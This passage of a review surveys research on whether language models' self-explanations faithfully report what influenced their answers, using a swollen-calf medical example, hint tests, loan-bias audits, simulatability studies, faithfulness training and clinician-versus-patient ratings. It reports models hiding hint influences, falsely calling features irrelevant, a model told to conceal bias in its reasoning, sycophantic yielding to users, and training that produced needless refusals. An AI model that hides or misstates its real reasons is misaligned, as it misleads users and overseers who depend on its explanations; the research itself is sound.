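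Users may see the hint mentioned even less often than these rates suggest, because many chatbots hide or collapse the chain of thought. In a rougher keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains and none of its answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they know about the hint's influence. A simpler explanation is that his prompt asked the models only to select an answer, not to explain it.

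*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the largest medical test of this kind. It gave seven models 1,804 questions, each asked once without a hint and once with each of 14 hints. The hints included a user's suggestion, a supposed clinical guideline and a claim about the model's own earlier answer. QwQ-32B admitted to hints most often, up to 84% of the time, compared with 20–30% for GPT-4o. In Young's test, however, QwQ-32B came second to last, with 56.3%.

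The published formula for the medical scores is also confusing. It counts the prompts on which the model both switched to the hinted answer and mentioned the hint, then divides by all prompts. A model that never switched would score zero, and a model could score 84% only by switching on at least 84% of prompts. Ji and colleagues report that QwQ-32B resisted hints better than average, so they probably divided by the number of switched answers instead.

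Acknowledgement rates vary so much that a single rate is of little use for judging a model unless the reader knows which hints and judge were used. But both studies found that models were especially unlikely to acknowledge the influence of an answer they had supposedly given earlier. The rate was 35.5% in Young's test and below 10% on average in the medical one.

### Influences that nobody planted

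With ordinary questions, researchers don't know in advance what influences a model's answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden influences on decisions about job, loan and university applications. They tested seven models, with between 1,336 and 2,500 applications per task. One language model read 30 applications and listed features that might affect a decision. Another wrote two versions of each application, one with a listed feature and one without it, and the model under test decided on both.

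The researchers then looked at the pairs where the two decisions differed. If a feature has no influence, the model should favour each version in about half of these pairs, so a clear imbalance shows an effect. They reported a hidden influence if the effect was statistically significant and the model's reasoning cited the feature in no more than 30% of these pairs.

The effects were small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the applicant's debts too high in one and acceptable in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Nobody had told the model to prefer these applicants, so it wasn't following instructions. But an effect this small can be detected only across many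 applications, and a rejected applicant couldn't tell whether religion had made the difference.

The method is generous about what counts as citing a feature. If a model writes that an applicant's heritage is irrelevant, the method treats the influence as disclosed, even if heritage did affect the decision. In that case the denial is false, which is worse for the reader than not mentioning heritage at all. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote that a feature was irrelevant, which is partly why it had few hidden influences by this measure.

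### Do these tests measure faithfulness at all?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests don't show whether an explanation is faithful to the model's real reasons, because they compare what the model writes in one situation with what it writes in another, not with the process inside it. They call what the tests measure *self-consistency* and consider it necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since the answer and the explanation could come from separate processes that happen to agree. For instance, a chatbot might have learned to mention any relative's opinion it sees, and that habit might be unconnected to how it chooses its advice.

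One study compared eight of the tests on 11 models, using 100 examples from each of five tasks. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, between 1% and 65% of explanations by Meta's LLaMA 2-7B passed, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, passed the hint test 100% of the time because it ignored the hints. It scored 0% on tests that damage or cut short the chain of thought because it ignored the chain of thought too. The tests can't all be measuring the same property, though they disagree partly because they examine different kinds of explanation.

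Researchers have two good replies. The first is that some questions about reasons concern only inputs and outputs. Comparing the chatbot's answers with and without the cousin's remark shows whether the remark changed the advice, so nobody has to look inside the model. Arcuschin and colleagues accordingly treat the chain of thought as an output to monitor and make no claim about the computation behind it. On this view, a failed hint test shows that the explanation left something out, whatever the mechanism. A passed test is weaker evidence because it covers only the hints that someone thought to try.

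The other reply is to measure something closer to the model's workings. Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, uses SHAP scores to estimate how much each word of the question contributes to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two patterns. A score of 1 means they match. Many of the average scores were close to zero, and few were above 0.2. Parcalabescu and Frank still describe CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency, because similar patterns don't prove that the same process produced both texts.

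Zaman and Srivastava, who object that a chain of thought can omit a hint and still be faithful, tested whether such a chain affects the answer. In the calf example, their method would take the reasoning that a chatbot wrote after reading about the cousin and paste it under the question without the cousin. It then measures the change in the probability of the hinted answer:

indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given the original question and the hinted reasoning) − P(hinted answer, given the original question and the original reasoning)

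When the hint came from a Stanford professor, the effect was above zero for all three small models, even though the chains never named the professor. The written reasoning therefore carried some of the hint's influence, which is good evidence against the claim that such chains are pure rationalisation. This doesn't help the reader much, because they can see that the argument favours one answer but can't tell what caused it to.

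Zaman and Srivastava also asked each question 128 times. Among 16 chains that had followed the professor's hint, the chance that at least one mentioned it was close to 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the other two small models. They conclude that a single chain often leaves out the hint because it is a compressed account. For hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, more attempts made little difference. A patient normally reads one explanation, so a hint that turns up somewhere in 16 attempts has mostly gone undisclosed. (Whether an explanation that omits a hint can still help someone predict the model's answers calls for a different test.)

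### What would settle the matter

Better experiments of the same kind could resolve some of the doubts. Testers could repeat the unaltered question many times to see how often the answer changes by chance. They could also delete the cited facts in every combination, which for five facts means 31 versions of the question. If the answer stayed the same with all five deleted, the stated reasons could hardly have been necessary. To distinguish being influenced by a hint from obeying it, testers could replace "the correct answer is B" with a casual remark like the cousin's, and tell the model to list everything that affected its answer.

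To settle the dispute over inner workings, researchers need models whose real reasons they already know. Arcuschin and colleagues made a start by giving Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or disfavour certain applicants and to hide this in its reasoning. Their method detected 34 of 40 hidden biases. When the instructions told the model to state its bias openly, in all 40 cases the method correctly reported no hidden bias. But using instructions brings back the problem of obedience, so training the bias into the model would be better. Researchers could then run all the rival tests on such models and discard those that miss a known reason.

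Even that wouldn't show whether an explanation draws on the same information as the answer. To test this, researchers would have to change something inside the model. Zaman and Srivastava cite work by Karvonen and Marks, who reduced racial and gender bias in models' decisions by altering their internal representations. Suppose a chatbot's explanation says that the cousin's suspicion affected its advice, and researchers suppress the internal trace of that remark without changing the question. If the advice switches to rest and the explanation stops citing the cousin, both probably depended on the same trace. If the advice switches but the explanation still cites the cousin, the explanation came from something else, even if the two had looked consistent from outside.

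## Testing whether explanations help predict the model

An explanation that leaves something out may still help a reader predict the model's answers to other questions. How much it helps is called its *simulatability*. In the calf example, a tester could show someone the user's question and the chatbot's advice, then ask what the chatbot would advise if both legs had swollen. The tester would then add the explanation and ask again. If the guesses improve over many such questions, the person has learned something about the chatbot from the explanations.

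*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this test, *counterfactual simulation*, from *forward simulation*, in which the predictor reads an explanation and guesses the model's answer to the same question. An explanation can easily pass forward simulation just by nearly stating the answer, for example by calling the swelling urgent.

### From accuracy to a gain

A predictor may do well without any explanation, so testers subtract what it could manage alone. They also allow for how much room it had to improve:

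normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor answers 70% of the changed questions correctly without the explanation and 79% with it. The explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the normalised gain is 30%. For a predictor that started at 85%, the same 9 points would be a gain of 60%. A gain of 100% means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanation made the predictions worse.

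### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) introduced this formula and applied it to 18 models from five families. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven public datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Every question had two possible answers. Except in the moral dilemmas, the two questions in a pair described real records that differed in at most two facts. Using real records avoided the medically inconsistent patients that a language model can create when it edits a case.

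Five other language models acted as predictors. Each saw the first question, the tested model's answer and the second question, and guessed the model's answer to the second question with and without the explanation. The table shows the smallest and largest model tested in each family. Its last column gives the share of pairs on which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five wrong |
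|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
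| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations from all 18 models improved prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% after normalising. In the Qwen 3 family, the gain grew with each increase in model size, but this pattern was weaker elsewhere. The largest gain came from Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a larger gain (33.8%) than the bigger Opus 4.5. Letting a model reason for longer before answering made little or no difference. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for the user were more informative than the chains of thought, which were about five times as long.

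Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. The label is a little harsh, because it also covers cases where the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation. But some explanations deserve it. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive into four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. But when the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

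### Where the gain comes from

A predictor might do better with any sensible explanation, whichever model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model that gave the same answer but belonged to a different family. They used the three best models in each family and excluded predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation.

| Family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
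|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was reliably more helpful for predicting its answers than another model's explanation. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time in the job, while Claude stressed her low pay, junior post, age and education. When the employee had more education and longer service, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors predicted a model's answer correctly with its own explanation and incorrectly with the other model's.

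Across the whole test, though, about nine-tenths of the gain remained after the swap. The explanations could still be true, because models that learned from much the same writing may weigh chest pain and age in similar ways, which would make a fair account of one model a partly fair account of another. But the result means that most of the measured benefit doesn't require self-knowledge. Even the remaining tenth may not require it, because the same learned association can shape a model's answers and its explanations separately.

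Some of the benefit may arise because explanations make predictors more confident that the model will keep its answer. Without an explanation, the predictors expected the answer to change in 17% to 39% of the cases in which it stayed the same. Explanations cut this to between 12% and 20%, and a confident argument from almost any source might do that. But this can't account for all of the benefit, because *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found the opposite bias in its own test, where predictors tended to repeat the model's original answer. Explanations reduced that bias too, most noticeably when the original answer was wrong. They helped both human participants and language models, though the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers had changed the questions.

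How much explanations help also depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors in Mayne's study gained only about 5 percentage points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. They were already right nearly 80% of the time, so they had less room to improve, but their normalised gain was also lower, at about 24% compared with roughly 34%. Similarly, a doctor might learn less about the chatbot from the calf reply than a layperson would, because the doctor would already have guessed most of its advice.

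Predictors may also ignore the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to predict the output of small classifiers, such as one that names a person's occupation from a biography. The test items were chosen so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which means a predictor that always gave the correct answer would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors with no examples or explanations scored above 70%, which required predicting at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Explanations added little. On a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, predictors scored the same with explanations from two different methods, although one associated dentists with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" and the other gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as a sign that someone was not a dentist.

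When the researchers hid the names of the occupations behind labels like "Class_0", the best explanation only revealed the name behind each label, without describing how the classifier worked. The predictors were fairly small and didn't reason before answering, so stronger ones may use explanations better. Explanations helped most clearly on hard tasks, such as telling annoyance from anger, where a predictor's own knowledge is of limited help.

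### Does this refute the pessimistic findings?

A model's explanation can improve most predictions of the model's answers and still leave out the influence that decided the original answer. Suppose a tester writes 100 variations on the question about the swollen calf. Most change a medical fact, and five remove only the cousin's remark. The figures below are invented.

| Change to the question | Questions | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
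|---|---|---|---|
| A medical fact | 95 | 67 | 79 |
| The cousin's remark removed | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 79 |

The explanation has a normalised gain of 30%, even though it misleads the predictor whenever the cousin's remark matters. A tester who wrote no questions where the remark matters would miss this.

The February 2026 study had few chances to find omissions like this, because its medical questions were lists of facts about a patient, with no worried cousin or planted hint. A bias as small as the one in favour of loan applicants from minority religions would also barely affect the study's average. Mayne and colleagues argue that tests based on hints will stop working as models learn to resist hints, and that predicting ordinary answers will remain informative. That is a good reason to use both kinds of test, but it doesn't mean their results will agree.

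The average gain varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where all the Gemma models' explanations made predictions worse (−30.4% for Gemma 3 12B). On the income questions, misleading explanations were more likely when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts and were not concealing prejudice. That seems fair for the income questions, though the analysis counts only cases that misled all five predictors.

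The explanations also omitted much of the information that would help predict the models' answers, even allowing for random variation in those answers. The researchers estimated that someone who knew Qwen 3 32B's most common answer to every question would reach a normalised gain of 77.8%, more than twice the gain from its explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the estimated maximum was 91.0%, while the gain from its explanations was 34.9%.

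The study refutes the view that self-explanations are worthless as evidence about a model. It measures how well they convey a model's general habits, so it doesn't contradict the finding that they leave out particular influences. A hospital choosing between two chatbots might reasonably care more about general habits, but the user with the swollen calf needs to know about a particular influence, the cousin.

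### Explanations that can be checked by running them

In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of self-explanation from models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The model either picked out the words that mattered most to its answer or wrote a counterfactual, a version of the text that would have changed the answer. In an earlier version of the work, *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024), the tasks were classifying food hazards and judging whether a text was positive or negative. The researchers requested each kind of explanation in a separate chat so that one couldn't influence the other.

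The explanations largely agreed with human judgement but only partly followed the models' actual decision process. Randl and colleagues describe the selected words as the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data. Counterfactuals often looked convincing too, but some didn't change the answer when the researchers ran them through the model. A model can easily write more, so the researchers had it make several varied attempts and kept those that worked. On average, this took a sixteenth of the time SHAP needed to score the words of the input. If one attempt in four works and the attempts are independent, eight attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success.

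The check has to take place in a fresh conversation. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that a model's answer to its own edited text could change significantly if the original answer and the request for a counterfactual were still in the chat. A user who asks "And if it hadn't swollen?" in the same conversation may get a different answer from someone who asks the same question in a new one.

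A counterfactual can also pass the check without showing which change mattered. A chatbot could say that it would have advised rest if the leg hadn't swollen or hurt and there had been no flight. That may be true, but it doesn't show which of the three details affected the advice. Harry Mayne, who led the more optimistic study of 18 models, was also the first author of *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), which found that models could usually write a counterfactual that worked, but changed far more than necessary. When asked for the smallest change, they often made edits that didn't change the answer. They didn't try to predict their own response to the edited text unless prompted, and prompting didn't help significantly.

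Attempts to make counterfactuals look better can make them less faithful, because the edits change the model's decision less often. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, this happened when prompts used a rationale to guide the edits, which made the changes smaller and closer to what people would choose.

A counterfactual that passes the check gives a lay reader reliable information in a form that patients tend to like, but it shows only that one change would have altered the answer. "If the swelling had gone down overnight, I would have advised rest" could be true of the chatbot that was also influenced by the cousin.

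### Training a model to give its reasons

If researchers can score faithfulness, they can also train models to raise the score. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. One question asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If inserting "secretly" changes the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", its explanation should mention that word.

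The reward for each explanation was 1 or 0:

reward = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and the answer changed, or if it does neither; otherwise 0

Half of the insertions had changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned them would earn only half the rewards. The researchers measured the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A score of 0.66 would mean, for instance, that explanations mentioned 83% of the insertions that changed the answer and 17% of those that didn't.

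Scores started near zero. After training, they reached 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B on inserted words, and 0.66 and 0.61 respectively on users' opinions. The models also improved on kinds of task they hadn't practised, with scores as high as 0.69. The paper gives the same figures for opinions in another experiment, in which models only had to say whether the insertion had changed their answer, so one set may be a copying error. Models trained for that yes-or-no task learned to detect influences but still did not disclose them in their explanations.

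Transfer between kinds of influence was much weaker. Llama scored 0.18 on opinions after training only on inserted words, and there was no comparable effect in the other direction or for Qwen. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence, which gives readers less context. Cheah and colleagues didn't measure whether the models got worse at the tasks themselves.

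Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models directly on simulatability. They rewarded reasoning that let another model predict what the answer would have been without a cue, such as a user's opinion. On one dataset, before training, the predictor detected 12% of the cases in which a cue changed the answer. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model noted her opinion without stating that it affected the answer. Afterwards, it explained that most people would disapprove, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

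The model still gave in to the user, but its reasoning now showed that it had. A chatbot trained this way might tell the user with the swollen calf that it would have suggested rest if the cousin hadn't suspected a clot.

On ordinary changed questions, the same method improved prediction by only about 2 percentage points. Training on cues didn't help with these questions, nor did training on these questions help with cues. The method also did little for cues that argued against an answer, where the combined score for detection and false alarms rose from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of one. It usually lowered accuracy on the tasks by 1 or 2 percentage points.

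### A better explanation or only a better score?

When a model's explanation doesn't match its behaviour, a developer can train either one to match the other. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Self-CTRL*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B how it handled requests that encouraged discrimination. It said it would refuse them, but it complied when asked to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. Training the explanations raised the normalised gain from −9% to 81% on requests near the line between harmless and harmful. Training the behaviour instead cut the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%. However, the gain fell to −29%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%.

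Some explanations satisfied the training objective but conveyed little information. The model often settled on the rule "be safe" for every situation. Nearly any response fits that rule, so the model never contradicted it. The researchers had to require specific rules and penalise needless refusals. Hase and Potts had a milder version of this problem. On two of their four datasets, ordinary predictions improved because the model's answers had become easier to guess, not because its reasoning was more informative.

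Cheah and colleagues acknowledge a similar doubt about their own results. Before training, they recorded which insertions changed each model's answers, and they never updated that record. Training may have changed a model's answers in ways that happened to fit the old record, which would raise the score even if disclosure had not improved.

The best evidence of real improvement comes from a task with known correct answers. Pres and colleagues trained a model to imitate tosses of 100 biased coins, each with its own name, and then to state how often a coin came up heads. For coins left out of the self-description training, the match between the stated and actual bias rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. Training on the correct figures for the other coins worked about as well. The model had learned to report a pattern in its own output, though a coin's bias is much simpler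 than the reasons for a medical recommendation.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested whether training on one measure also improved scores on others. Four of their tests altered the written reasoning, for example by inserting a mistake or rephrasing the opening. Training on one of these tests raised the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. Chance alone would give about 36, so this is only modest evidence of a shared improvement. Training on inserted mistakes lowered the rephrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Training on a different test, which removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model itself, improved the text-based scores more often, in 47 of 55 comparisons.

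Developers who train a model on a faithfulness score should therefore test it with other measures and on kinds of influence not covered in that training. On present evidence, a chatbot trained to disclose users' opinions might well mention the cousin, but nobody has shown that it would also disclose favouring a loan applicant because of their religion.

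## How clinicians and patients judge the same explanation

A doctor reading the reply about the swollen calf may notice that it doesn't warn about breathlessness, while the patient may notice only that it's short and says what to do. Several teams have asked clinicians and lay readers to rate the same texts, and the teams usually report that the two groups judge them differently. The evidence for a real difference is weaker than those reports suggest, mainly because the groups have rarely answered the same questions.

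### Ninety replies, two rating forms

After their hint and deletion tests, Afolabi and colleagues had people rate the models' answers. They drew 30 posts at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where users ask doctors medical questions, and prompted ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro for one concise answer to each. Five physicians and ten lay people then rated all 90 answers. The raters saw the original post but not the model's name, and they saw the three answers to each post in random order.

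Both groups used scales from 1 to 5, but no criterion appeared on both forms.

| Raters | Criterion | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians | Medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians | Completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians | Appropriate urgency | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Physicians | Potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
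| Lay people | Actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people | Ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Lay people | Trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

Afolabi and colleagues report that physicians rated the models clearly differently and that lay raters found all three about equally good, but the detailed results don't match the claim about lay raters. Lay raters put ChatGPT 0.71 points above Gemini for actionability, a wider gap than the physicians' 0.54 for accuracy, and put Gemini 0.37 points above ChatGPT for ease of understanding. Only their trustworthiness ratings were nearly the same across models. The models look alike when the three lay criteria are averaged (4.06, 3.94 and 3.89) because differences in opposite directions partly cancel out. The physicians gave the models similar scores for logical consistency, the item on their form closest to the quality of an explanation.

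ChatGPT came first on all five of the physicians' criteria and on two of the three lay criteria. On the third, ease of understanding, it came last and Gemini came first. The winner in this experiment therefore depended more on the criterion than on who was rating. The physicians might well have agreed that Gemini was the easiest to read, but they didn't rate ease of understanding.

The physicians' ranking for completeness is also the lay ranking for actionability. A fuller reply has room for more steps to take, which may be all there is to it. (Claude's completeness may have suffered from a cap of 300 tokens, a little over 200 words, which the researchers set because its interface requires a limit.)

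### Fuller answers and harder reading

In the result that has drawn most attention, which concerns only ChatGPT, lay people tended to find replies harder to understand when physicians gave them higher marks for accuracy and completeness. Afolabi and colleagues averaged each group's marks for each reply and correlated the two sets of averages. The correlations were −0.37 for accuracy and −0.38 for completeness, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation.

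A reply about the calf could easily show the same pattern. A physician would rate it higher if it also mentioned breathlessness, the blood test, the ultrasound scan and the less likely causes, but each addition would give the user more to read. The three models' average scores fit this pattern, since ChatGPT scored highest for completeness and lowest for ease, and Gemini the reverse.

But the correlations are weak evidence. Each covers 30 replies and accounts for only about 14% of the variation in ease. The 95% interval for the completeness correlation runs from about −0.65 to −0.02, so the true relation could be strong or close to nothing. The other two models showed no sign of it, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.13. The researchers also calculated 45 correlations, apparently without correcting for the number of tests. About two would pass the usual significance threshold by chance.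 Eight did, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them, but it could explain any one.

In the same figures, the physicians' marks for logical consistency correlated positively with all three lay criteria for all three models, a more consistent pattern that the paper gives little attention. Four of these nine correlations were significant, and the largest was 0.50, between logic and lay trust in ChatGPT's replies. Both groups seem to like logically consistent replies. Part of the correlation may instead arise because physicians find clearly written replies more logical.

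The choice of raters limits what the experiment can show. The lay people were about 25 on average, and all had or were studying for a degree, so they probably found the replies easier to understand than most patients would. None of them was reading about their own symptoms. The physicians were mostly residents, doctors still in specialist training, and their fields included radiology and anaesthetics.

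The replies were also rather good, with physicians flagging an invented fact in only one of 450 judgements. We can't tell from texts with so few serious errors whether lay readers would miss them, which is the main worry about lay ratings.

### Parents and heart specialists

Han, Barnes and colleagues (2026) came closer to asking both groups the same thing in a Stanford study, *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*. For each of 50 children in a cardiac intensive care unit, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini summarised two consecutive days' notes in six to eight sentences for the family. Eight paediatric cardiologists and ten parents of heart patients divided up the summaries, and two people from each group read each one alongside the original notes. Like simplified radiology reports, these summaries are explanations only in the looser sense.

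Every question had a four-point scale. Only helpfulness came up on both forms, and the wording differed.

| Raters | Question | Average (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | How helpful for understanding the changes in condition or treatment | 3.25 |
| Parents | How helpful to receive while their own child was in hospital | 3.26 |
| Parents | How helpful on top of what the medical team already tells them | 3.36 |
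| Cardiologists | How helpful for a patient's family | 2.97 |

The difference was statistically significant (P = .007) but modest. If each of the 100 marks from parents is paired with each of the 100 from cardiologists, the published test statistic implies that the parent's mark was higher in about 61% of pairs, counting ties as half. With no difference between the groups, this would be 50%. The researchers' test treated the marks as independent, although each rater had marked several summaries.

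The cardiologists predicted what a family would find helpful, while the parents judged for themselves. The cardiologists may have been wrong about helpfulness because they underestimate how much families gain from a plain summary. Or they may have marked down summaries that left out something a family ought to know. They gave the summaries 3.19 for accuracy, 3.04 for completeness and 2.96 for needing no revision. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to check whether the disagreement was concentrated in the incomplete summaries. Han and colleagues note that parents found some summaries very helpful that clinicians had rated low, but they don't relate these cases to the completeness scores.

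Attitudes to AI may also have affected the ratings. Parents reported more familiarity and comfort with language models than cardiologists did, and believed more strongly that the models have a role in medicine. Raters with that outlook may score anything a chatbot writes half a point higher.

The paper also states that physicians judged accuracy less favourably than parents did, but parents were not asked about accuracy. They rated readability at 3.36, even though the summaries averaged a grade level of 10.6 and the prompt had asked for 6 to 8. Parents of heart patients may already know many of the long words.

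### Radiology reports in plain language

The largest body of ratings comes from radiology. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) pooled 38 studies with 12,922 simplified reports, 387 lay raters and 121 clinicians. Only 12 of the studies used both groups. Studies that used lay raters typically had 17 of them, and the typical number of clinicians per study was three.

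Lay people mostly said how well they understood a report. Their marks averaged 4.04 out of 5 for the simplified versions and 2.16 for the originals. Clinicians rated the simplified versions on other things:

| Clinicians' criterion | Average (1–5) | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.53 | 4.30–4.76 | 14 |
| Accuracy | 4.45 | 4.27–4.63 | 27 |
| Simplicity | 4.32 | 3.97–4.67 | 8 |
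| Suitable to release to patients | 3.93 | 3.10–4.77 | 3 |
| No potential for harm | 3.79 | 3.10–4.51 | 6 |

Clinicians' average score for simplicity was higher than lay people's average score for understanding, so these figures don't show that clinicians are the stricter group. These two measures are the closest the studies come to a shared question. Clinicians may have thought the reports slightly easier than lay readers found them, but the averages come from different sets of studies and the interval is wide, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

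Clinicians were more cautious when asked whether the reports could harm patients. The average harm rating of 3.79 comes from 42 raters and 122 reports, so it is much less certain than the figure for accuracy. Their caution is still reasonable, because about 7% of simplified reports contained an error and 0.9% contained a clinically significant one. A patient with no medical training and no access to the scan could find a report with such an error perfectly clear.

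In the one study that asked about trust, 32 patients trusted the radiologists' reports slightly more than the simplified ones (4.48 versus 4.09), although the simplified reports were easier to read. Other research that Alabed and colleagues discuss found that patients want both versions side by side and accept AI-written explanations as long as a clinician supervises them.

### Physicians' answers, rewritten

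*Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' written answers with those of five language models. The questions came from US National Institutes of Health websites and iCliniq, an online consultation service. Some models wrote their own answers, with or without an instruction to show empathy. In another condition, they rewrote the physician's answer to make it clearer and warmer. The researchers report that no model surpassed physicians on "epistemic criteria" (those concerned with knowledge), but patients consistently preferred the rewritten answers for clarity and emotional tone.

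Barone and colleagues compare evaluations by human patients with what they call "simulated expert assessment". The two appear to differ as one would expect of experts and patients, but because the experts were simulated, the comparison can't show how practising clinicians would have marked the same answers.

One of the study's measures also favored physicians. Software scored each model's answer by how close its meaning was to the physician's, with 1 for an identical meaning, so no model could score higher than the physician. The best rewritten versions reached 0.93. The researchers acknowledge that a measure like this can miss a wrong dose.

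The patients' preference is plausible, given that the physicians' answers had average grade levels of about 11.5 to 12.5, roughly the end of American high school. By default, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote answers that were harder to read, at a grade level of about 17. Instructing GPT-5 to be empathetic lowered its level by up to 6.87 grades. The answers patients liked best were rewritten from the physicians' own, so patients seem to have objected more to the wording than to the content. This is some evidence that the same answer can satisfy an expert and suit a lay reader.

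### What each group asks for

In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) re-examined 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about guidance they could act on in their usual work, while the AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clearest divide was between clinicians and the people who build the tools, and a patient would probably have agreed with the clinicians.

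Clinicians also said that their need for explanation depends on the case. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* reports interviews with 14 critical care clinicians in Australia, who worked through scenarios with explanations that sometimes conflicted. Six linked the need for an explanation to the complexity of the patient or the decision. A nurse said that choosing a bed needs little explanation, whereas a pneumonia that might be mistaken for another lung disease needs more. Two thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did.

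Seven of the 14 wanted explanations that matched how they already thought about a case. A senior doctor in neonatal care judged one method by its plausibility, preferring it because "it fits with my ground truth". But four said a plausible explanation could challenge their view as well as reinforce it. One senior doctor would "have to rethink" if an explanation that contradicted their view made sense.

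In the design studies that Alabed and colleagues review, patients wanted a plain statement of whether a result was normal, what it meant for them and what would happen next. They also wanted advice on urgency, questions to take to their appointment, and tact about bad news. Much of this would also improve an explanation for a clinician. The two readers differ in the action they need to decide on, since a doctor reading about the calf wants to know whether to order a scan and the patient wants to know whether to leave work early.

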